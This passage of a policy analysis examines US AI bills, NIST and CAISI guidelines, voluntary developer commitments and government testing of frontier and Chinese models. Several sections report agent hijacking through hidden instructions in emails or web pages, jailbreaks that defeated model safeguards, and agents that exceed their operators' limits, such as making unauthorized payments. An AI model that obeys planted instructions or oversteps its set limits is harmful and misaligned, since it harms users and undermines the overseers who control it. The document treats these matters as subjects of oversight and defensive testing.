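Delay is a more immediate problem for the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would not take effect until December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem. The wait would give the centre time to hire evaluators and write standards. The Commerce secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but would have to use them before the system meant to supply the evidence was ready.

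It is also doubtful whether one office should both advise and police developers. If the centre helped a company design its safeguards, it might be slow to admit later that they had failed. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by moving enforcement to the new under secretary, but would separate it from the government's most experienced testers. The SAFE AI Act would give the centre's experts more influence over what companies do, which would make it harder for them to remain neutral advisers. Congress could keep testing and enforcement in separate offices and require them to share findings, so that the testers supplied the evidence and another official decided on the penalty.

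The government can coerce developers even if the centre stays voluntary. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, which would carry time limits and a right to a hearing. Anthropic's own draft would go further by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model.

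## Do voluntary guidelines change what developers do?

The bills for a voluntary centre are based on the assumption that developers will follow good advice from NIST even though they are free to ignore it. There is little direct evidence that the leading AI developers follow it. NIST's advice has had the most influence where a buyer, a court or a legislature attached consequences to it.

### How NIST writes a guideline

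NIST usually asks the public for information, publishes a draft, collects comments and revises the text, sometimes more than once. NIST decides what to change, without a vote by commenters. Its AI Risk Management Framework, which offers general advice to any organization that builds or uses AI, followed this process. NIST released a first draft in March 2022, held a workshop, asked for comments on a second draft and published version 1.0 in January 2023.

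Comments can still shape the guidelines. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched, sent NIST a detailed response to its first draft on the misuse of powerful models, and claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. This process favours organizations that can afford to write detailed comments. But the adopted recommendations don't prove the capture that Cruz feared, since some may simply be good technical corrections.

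A voluntary consensus standard needs broad agreement in a standards development organization, where NIST can take part but cannot dictate the outcome. The process can be slow, and few of the people affected by AI have the time or expertise to join it. But competing companies have already accepted the resulting standard, so a buyer can put it in a contract without appearing to favour one supplier.

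NIST is trying to shorten this process with "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. The pilot covers two subjects. NIST published a full draft on documenting models and datasets in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. Its proposal on testing was still an outline at the end of July. NIST expects any standards body that takes up either text to change it.

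### What NIST has published

AI 800-1, the guideline aimed most directly at frontier developers, covers preventing the misuse of models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Its second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The draft quotes President Biden's executive order as part of its mandate, but President Trump revoked that order five days after the draft appeared. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the second consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and it still listed no final version that December. Companies can use a draft, but a buyer or a judge has less reason to treat it as settled practice.

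The centre has since published more on how to measure models than on what developers should do about the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft for technical staff who test language models with fixed sets of questions or tasks. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

AI 800-3 covers the statistical analysis of benchmark scores. A model that answers 82% of a benchmark's questions correctly is not necessarily better than one that answers 80%, because the gap may depend on which questions the benchmark included. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much different sources contribute to the variation in scores. They tried the method on results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks.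 NIST says that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from NIST's laboratories, describes a broader, four-stage method for building a test around an organization's own purpose. A hospital could use it to test a billing assistant on the questions its patients ask, which a general benchmark would not cover.

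Work on AI agents has moved fastest. The centre began its agent standards initiative in February 2026 to help industry lead the writing of standards, according to the unsigned summary site *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. In the same month, another part of NIST published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, NIST published ten principles that treat each agent as a separate, traceable identity with minimal access that its owner can revoke. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology cannot fully meet all ten.

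Also in October, three months after the Hugging Face breach, the centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advice on agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten practices, from preparation to reporting. It advises developers to give agents only the access a task requires, restrict communication between agents, and limit network connections to an approved list where possible. It also advises them to expect agents to find and exploit weak points often, and to build ways to stop agents quickly.

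The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the limits its operator set. Misbehavior that results mainly from an attacker tricking the agent does not count, because the attacker gave the instruction. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment on its own. The document defines near misses separately, which should help developers learn from failures that hurt nobody.

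National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the NIST document as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. Its last three practices cover contact with affected parties, notice to the government and public disclosure, but the document does not require developers to follow them.

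NIST is preparing more guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guidance on responding to computer incidents, possibly with a separate part on AI that causes harm without any attack. The plan follows a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presents the workshop's findings. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them. Later that month it opened comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that an AI system gives its user (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

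| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Managing AI risk in any organization | Final, January 2023; under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Applying the framework to generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | First draft, January 2026 |
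| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published, 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing tests for a particular use | First draft, August 2026 |
| Key Practices | Agents that exceed their instructions | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI systems and defences | Draft, comments until 18 December 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift | First draft, comments until 22 February 2027 |

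NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is the main finished text that other institutions can refer to, and it is almost four years old. NIST says it is revising version 1.0, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water.

### How advice becomes an obligation

Government purchasing is the most direct way for voluntary guidelines to change what developers do. Defence contracts require companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information to protect it according to NIST's SP 800-171, and the Pentagon can withhold work from those that don't comply. An agency could do the same with AI by requiring suppliers to report test results in the way AI 800-2 recommends.

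The defence example also shows that a guideline written into contracts needs a system of checks to give it force. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the contractors it audited were not applying the required controls consistently, and contractors had largely vouched for their own compliance. The Pentagon later built a certification programme that requires outside assessments for some contracts.

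Guidelines can also influence developers through the courts, though more slowly. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and lawyers can compare its conduct with a published guideline. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which adapts the agency's cybersecurity advice to AI, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A court could still decide that a company took reasonable care without following the profile, or failed to despite following it.

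Insurers can add pressure by asking about a company's precautions before they set a price. This works best when they have enough past claims to know which precautions reduce losses. Few claims have arisen from frontier models, so an insurer would struggle to decide how large a discount to give a developer for following AI 800-1.

State laws can refer to NIST's work directly, and three states have taken different approaches. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST could change the terms of the defence by editing the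 profile.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, relied on NIST more heavily. It required companies using AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme, and named NIST's framework as one standard for judging whether the programme was reasonable. Following the framework could also support a defence. But legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, and revisited its text in 2026. Companies that adopted the framework to gain the defence could not be sure the defence would remain in the law.

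California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, though the law does not name NIST. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company can therefore choose which NIST methods to adopt, but it must follow the commitments it writes into its framework.

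### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST has issued voluntary guidelines before, in its Cybersecurity Framework, which organizes advice on protecting computer systems. President Obama ordered the work in 2013, and NIST published the first version in February 2014. That December the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act gave NIST a continuing duty to support voluntary, industry-led standards and best practices for critical infrastructure. In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework.

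This history is encouraging for supporters of the voluntary AI bills. The framework began under a Democratic president, gained a basis in law, and then took on a larger role under a Republican one. The 2017 order required federal agencies to use it but left private companies free to choose, which bears on the Competitive Enterprise Institute's fear of gradual regulation.

Measuring how many companies chose the framework has been difficult. In 2016 the research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 338 American IT and security professionals for Tenable, a security company, and 29% said their organizations used the framework, a respectable share after two years. But the figure was self-reported, and an organization could count as a user whether it had reorganized its defences or only borrowed a checklist.

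The government knew even less about adoption of the framework. In 2022, when the framework was eight years old, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agencies responsible for 16 critical infrastructure sectors had determined the extent of adoption in only three. This suggests that the adoption reviews in H.R. 9363 would achieve little unless companies agreed at an early stage what counts as adoption and shared evidence of it.

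Compulsory use did not guarantee good security either. For fiscal 2020, three years after President Trump's order, inspectors general rated the information security programmes of only 7 of 23 large civilian agencies as effective, according to the GAO. The agencies might have done worse without the framework, but nobody ran a comparison to find out.

Frontier AI developers may also have less to learn from a guideline than a water company does from the Cybersecurity Framework. That framework gave thousands of organizations a common way to arrange precautions that specialists already understood. The handful of frontier companies are working on problems that nobody has solved, and their staff often know more about their own models than the officials advising them.

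### What frontier developers have done

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including most large American developers.

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. NIST did not release the first draft of AI 800-1 until July 2024, so the draft cannot have prompted those policies. Developers have also influenced the guidelines. NIST said in its notice for AI 800-2 that the draft reflects the centre's experience of evaluating models with leading American developers. When a company's practice matches a guideline, the company may have changed its behaviour,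 or the guideline may describe what the company was already doing.

A promise that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 influenced them more directly. Twenty eventually signed up and agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several met the deadline. xAI published a draft, missed its own May deadline for a final version and released one in August. The public deadline seems to have helped, though the companies could decide how demanding their frameworks would be.

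The most systematic study of such promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

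The study could credit only the security measures that companies disclosed, and a company may have good reason to keep its measures secret. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have protected their models. A high score can overstate what a company does, since it can describe a procedure well and apply it badly.

For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade developers on a wider range of safety practices. Anthropic received the highest grade in the summer 2025 edition, a C+, and the highest grade that winter was also a C+. Meta and xAI were in the D range both times. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its experts had to rely on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom grades suggests that shared voluntary expectations have not made developers equally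 careful. It also fits the view that a company's leadership matters more than outside advice.

Developers in a hurry have also departed from expected practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but didn't publish its model card, a summary of how the model works and how the company tested it, until weeks later. No agency could penalize Google for the delay, and the pressure to publish the card came from journalists, researchers and politicians.

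The clearest sign that anyone uses the centre's recent guidance comes from other testers. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) directs readers to AI 800-2 for advice on evaluating agents, although NIST had issued it as a draft. Shared methods make government institutes' results easier to compare, which is useful even if developers ignore those methods. But the voluntary bills promise more than this, that companies will build or release their models differently.

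The White House accord of September 2026 should be easier to check than most earlier promises, because its signatories have deadlines for carrying it out. After 31 December, outsiders will be able to count how many companies have hired auditors and formed monitoring teams, if the companies disclose it.

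## Can testing by consent find what matters?

The centre can write guidelines whether or not developers intend to follow them, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The largest American developers have done so since 2024, but the centre has published few of the results. Most of its public reports concern Chinese models, which it can test without an agreement.

### What the developers agreed to

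OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. The institute would receive their major new models before and after release, research risks jointly with them, and suggest safety improvements. MeriTalk reports that the centre had renegotiated both agreements by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

NIST's announcement of the May agreements is the fullest public account of the terms. Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps because a model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

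The announcement omits how long before release the testers receive a model, how long they can keep it, whether they see the developer's own test results, and who decides what to publish. It is also unclear whether all five developers accepted the same terms. White House officials had the centre take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

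### How the centre tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the centre's methods in the most detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The centre ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly.

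The centre compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks. The tasks included 285 hacking puzzles, faults in real software for the model to repair, advanced science questions and problems from school mathematics contests. Software can mark most of these, because a puzzle has a known solution and repaired code either passes or fails its tests. Another AI model marks the short answers on one of the science benchmarks.

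Some of the tasks are secret, because a model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark during training. In PortBench, which the centre wrote and has not published, a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, against 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The gap was narrower on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre's own software test found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

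To combine results from different benchmarks, the centre uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. The centre finds the values that best fit all the results and puts the models on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

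CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The centre also put DeepSeek's model eight months behind the frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

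When a developer volunteers its model, the centre gives its findings to that developer. It has no such arrangement with DeepSeek or Z.ai, and it publishes its findings on their models.

### The published results

The first results under the agreements came out in late 2024, from joint tests with the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published their findings afterwards. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of a public set of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) on Claude, and most worked. The institutes warned in both reports that they had had limited time for testing.

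Another early study looked at agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. NIST tested agents powered by the same Claude model, which had been among the best at resisting such attacks in an existing test. The most effective attack in that test had succeeded 11% of the time, but the testers developed a new one that succeeded 81% of the time. The model's good score against old attacks was therefore of little use in predicting how it would cope with a determined opponent.

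Since then, the centre's main published evaluations have been of Chinese models, with American models as the comparison.

| Model | Published | Scope | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, four US models | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
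| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, three US models | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguard tests | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking tests only, with UK AISI | Well below the strongest US models |

The first DeepSeek report found the largest differences in security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

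The centre also measures how closely models follow the Chinese government's line. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. This may interest a newspaper or a school choosing a model, but it has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on Moonshot's next model, came closest to measuring a practical danger. It describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took as evidence that it could attack a small, poorly defended company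 on its own if someone gave it initial access. However, the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

### Are the comparisons fair?

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, compared with eight months in the centre's tests. The centre replies that it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. It also used two benchmarks that DeepSeek could not have trained on. This is a good answer to the charge that it picked favourable tests, but the measured lag still depends on which tests it chose.

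The centre gave equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 were at most three percentage points apart on the three mathematics benchmarks. Abstract reasoning had only one benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek's model 46%. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics could conclude from the same results that DeepSeek had almost caught up.

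The cost comparison also depends on which American model is used. In 2025 the centre reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the centre's criteria for comparison with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks the centre could compare. That result favoured the Chinese company, so it is some evidence that the centre does not adjust its findings to suit the administration.

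In the safeguard tests for its GLM-5.2 evaluation, the centre ran American models as the public gets them, including any filters the developer adds around the model. It ran the Chinese models as downloaded files on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai or DeepSeek may use on their own services. The centre acknowledges that testing through those services could give different results. This method makes sense for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it cannot establish whether Z.ai's own service is less safe than OpenAI's.

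The centre switched off the American developers' outer filters for the capability tests to measure their models' full abilities. The lag in hacking ability therefore overstates the American lead in what an ordinary customer can use. A criminal might get more help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one whose filters work.

Scores also differ slightly between reports. The centre's report on GLM-5.2 puts the model at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The joint report on Kimi K3, published the same month, puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark and does not explain the difference. This doesn't change the ranking, but it is another reason not to read much into small gaps in scores.

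Political officials have been less cautious than the testers. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to MeriTalk, the testers warned in the report that their measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and did not claim that any model was better overall. Readers who see only the press release may trust the centre's work less than it deserves.

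### What consent leaves out

Brief access is a problem even when a developer cooperates. Testers need time to adapt an attack to a new model, as the hijacking study showed, and an early test may cover a version that the developer changes before release. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its files, and because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their hacking tests. As a result, their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

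Testers may also lack information that only the developer has, such as the model's training data, how it behaved in internal tests and what the company plans to connect it to. The May announcement does not promise access to any of this. It also does not give the centre a role in supervising a developer's own experiments, so a good evaluation of an OpenAI model might not have revealed the weak test environment that led to the Hugging Face breach.

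When testers find a flaw, the developer may be willing to fix it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. In some circumstances, the weaknesses would have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a way around its safeguards, which led it to redesign them.

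These cases are good evidence that voluntary testing can make products safer. But OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to fix flaws that could harm their customers, and they could fix them without giving up a product. A developer has much less reason to accept a finding that would delay a profitable model for months.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's equivalent for Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that the centre had. Transformer thinks the British institute, which has a much larger budget and staff, is better at this work.

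The missing credits do not prove that the centre found nothing. Its findings may have been classified, or the companies may have agreed not to publish them. UK AISI may also have had the models for longer. But OpenAI had publicly credited the centre's work less than a year earlier, so a reader would expect a similar credit here. Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is finding less or its findings are no longer being made public.

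The centre's findings may not have reached the people making decisions either. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days before the government restricted Mythos and Fable in June, and Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. White House officials also told the centre that month to stop publishing its assessments, although the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July.

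### What the confidentiality rules would do

Both main bills would protect information that developers share with the centre, partly through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption already covers trade secrets and confidential business information. But if a requester sues, the agency may have to show that the company keeps the information private and that releasing it would cause harm.

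The bills rely on a different exemption, section 552(b)(3), which covers records that another law specifically protects. A court would mainly have to decide whether a record falls within the protected category. This would give companies more certainty than they have now, because confidentiality would not depend on the centre winning an argument about business harm every time a journalist or competitor asked for a file.

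The bills differ on who else could see or use the material. The table compares S. 3952 with H.R. 9363 as introduced.

| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Anything the company considers confidential | Anything a developer provides for the centre's work |
| Release under FOIA | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publication | Aggregated information with identities removed | Only with the developer's consent |
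| Access for other agencies | Aggregated information with identities removed | No specific limit |
| Use in regulation | No separate rule | Barred at every level of government |

The case for strongly protecting the material developers share is that they control access to it. A company that hands over a model without its safeguards gives the government evidence that could embarrass the company, help a competitor or support a lawsuit. If it expects the material to leak or reach a regulator, it may send less or send it later.

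Aviation offers some support for this argument. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use those reports to punish them. This gives safety researchers information that people would otherwise have a reason to hide. But the protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and neither AI bill's confidentiality clause has a similar exception for serious danger.

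It is also unclear how much more access the new rules would bring, because the centre already gets considerable access without them. Five leading developers have signed agreements, and developers frequently supply models with their safeguards removed. A statutory ban on regulatory use might persuade developers to share more sensitive material, such as details of training or internal test results. It might also attract smaller companies that cannot afford lawyers to negotiate their own terms.

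The access rule in S. 3952 has a clearer drawback. Only the company and the centre could see confidential content, whereas experts from other agencies take part in tests under the current agreements. Suppose a developer gives the centre records showing that its model can fill a gap in a published recipe for a biological weapon. Read literally, the bill would stop the centre from showing them to a weapons scientist at the Energy Department. The developer could still send the records directly to the department, but the centre could pass on only aggregated information with the company's identity removed. There are so few frontier developers that people might still work out which company it was, so a cautious director might release nothing.

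The rule has no exception for Congress either. FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, but a company could argue that S. 3952's separate access limit does. The committees that oversee the centre might then struggle to find out whether it had missed a danger or had warned a developer who ignored it.

H.R. 9363 would handle the biological example better at first, because the centre could consult weapons experts and the director could send an assessment directly to the National Security Council. Agencies with power over the developer would find it harder to act later. The bill would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the developer's information to regulate its related activities, even if the information showed an immediate threat to life. A regulator could look for the same facts elsewhere, but the developer might argue that the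 regulator was still relying on the protected material.

It is also unclear how much the centre could publish. H.R. 9363 lets the director publish evaluations, but bars the release of information from developers without their consent. This would rarely limit what the centre could publish about a model anyone can download, but almost every result for an unreleased model depends on something the developer supplied, including the model itself. A developer could argue that the consent rule covers the centre's conclusions, while the director could argue that they belong to the government. The bill does not settle this, so the testing agreement would need to.

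The FOIA exemption is the easiest of these rules to defend because it protects companies from speculative records requests without stopping officials from sharing information with each other. The limits on access within government and on regulatory use need exceptions for serious and imminent danger. The access rule in S. 3952 should also let cleared experts from other agencies see the evidence. Companies might share slightly less with these changes, but the government could act on what it learned.

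Without such exceptions, the centre could still publish a new test of the model after its release, but the people it wanted to protect would already be exposed to the model.

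## What a statute would protect, and what it would not

Either S. 3952 or H.R. 9363 would protect the centre's existence much better than its work. Congress can decide by law what the centre may do with a developer's secrets, but the executive branch would still run the centre. An administration could comply fully with either bill and still leave the centre with an acting head, few staff and no published results.

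### What the law could require

As introduced, H.R. 9363 requires the Commerce secretary to establish the centre in NIST within 60 days of enactment and appoint a director within three months. If either bill became law, only Congress could close the centre or move it to another department. The president could not do so alone, because Congress let the last general power to reorganize agencies by presidential plan expire in 1984.

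The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court order an agency to take an action it has unlawfully withheld. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that a law requires. H.R. 9363 sets deadlines for the secretary to appoint the centre's first director and for the director to publish a definition of the systems the bill covers, so a court could probably order either action. It could not choose the director or write the definition. The duty to "evaluate and improve security measures" is probably too broad to enforce, since the court would have to decide how many evaluations are enough.

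A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff whom the failure has harmed, and general worry about AI does not count as harm. The centre makes no grants and issues no licences, so few people would suffer a loss that courts recognize if it stopped operating.

H.R. 9363 would also require an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget, its goals and any staff shortages that keep the director from doing the job. The annual report in S. 3952 would cover only the consortium's contributions. If a report is missing, courts generally leave it to Congress to pursue, and the majority party controls the strongest tools for doing so, such as subpoenas. In August 2026, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) asked Kratsios to brief them on a White House research programme, and conceded that as the minority they could not compel him to testify. Democrats will control the committee from January.

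### Offices that already had a statute

The closest precedent is the Minority Business Development Agency, another part of the Commerce Department. President Nixon created its forerunner by executive order in 1969, and Congress put the agency into law in 2021. In March 2025 President Trump ordered it and six other bodies to drop whatever work the law did not require and cut the rest to the legal minimum. Commerce then moved to dismiss nearly all of the agency's staff. Twenty-one states sued, and in May a federal judge in Rhode Island ordered the administration to reverse the cuts. The judge ruled for the states again in November.

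The statute mattered because the judge could compare the remaining staff with the duties Congress had assigned. A court could not do that for an office that exists only at a secretary's discretion. But the states had standing to sue because they stood to lose funding and services for local businesses, and few plaintiffs could show a similar loss from cuts to the centre.

The National Center for Education Statistics does work closer to the centre's. Federal law requires it to collect and report data, gives its commissioner a six-year term and sets a deadline of 1 June for its main annual report. The office continued to exist in law, but in February 2025 the administration removed the commissioner, Peggy Carr, about two years before her term ended. The following month it cut the staff from about 100 to three, according to The Hechinger Report, and the annual report then missed its deadline.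 In July the Supreme Court let the wider layoffs at the Education Department go ahead while lawsuits continued.

A fixed term therefore offers limited protection. *Dem lawmakers question Trump firing of science advisers* (Harvey, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed every member of the National Science Foundation's board, although they also serve six-year terms. Even a clause that allows removal only for misconduct or neglect may not prevent a dismissal. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two federal boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the boards' statutes contained such clauses.

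Money that Congress has appropriated may not arrive either. In their August letter, House Science Committee Democrats accused the National Science Foundation of failing to spend its appropriation while the White House found funds for its own priorities. In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid during a lawsuit over whether it had to spend the money.

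### Two names and a web page

The institute began losing staff before it was renamed. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and news outlets soon reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recently hired employees, some of them at the institute. Public accounts do not establish how many people the institute lost. Neither bill would have prevented this, because neither sets a minimum number of staff. H.R. 9363 would at least have required the secretary to report the staffing gaps to Congress each year.

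The renaming followed in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* as Lutnick's plan, made under the president's direction. The second renaming came after a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to a passing mention in ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*.

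Either bill would set the centre's name in law, though an administration could still use another name in public. In September 2025, for example, President Trump authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Defense Department, whose legal name only Congress can change.

A statute would do more to protect the centre's mission, which is currently a list on a government web page. Most of the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are duties in H.R. 9363, so the bill would largely turn current practice into law. The introduced bill omits one current task, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre could keep doing that work, but a future secretary could drop it without breaking the law.

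### Burns, Fall and the acting director

Accounts differ on whether Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, briefly held the director's job in April 2026 or was only about to. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation after the White House realized where he had worked. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, cites sources who say the change came earlier, during his onboarding. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), says he was hired and then fired within days.

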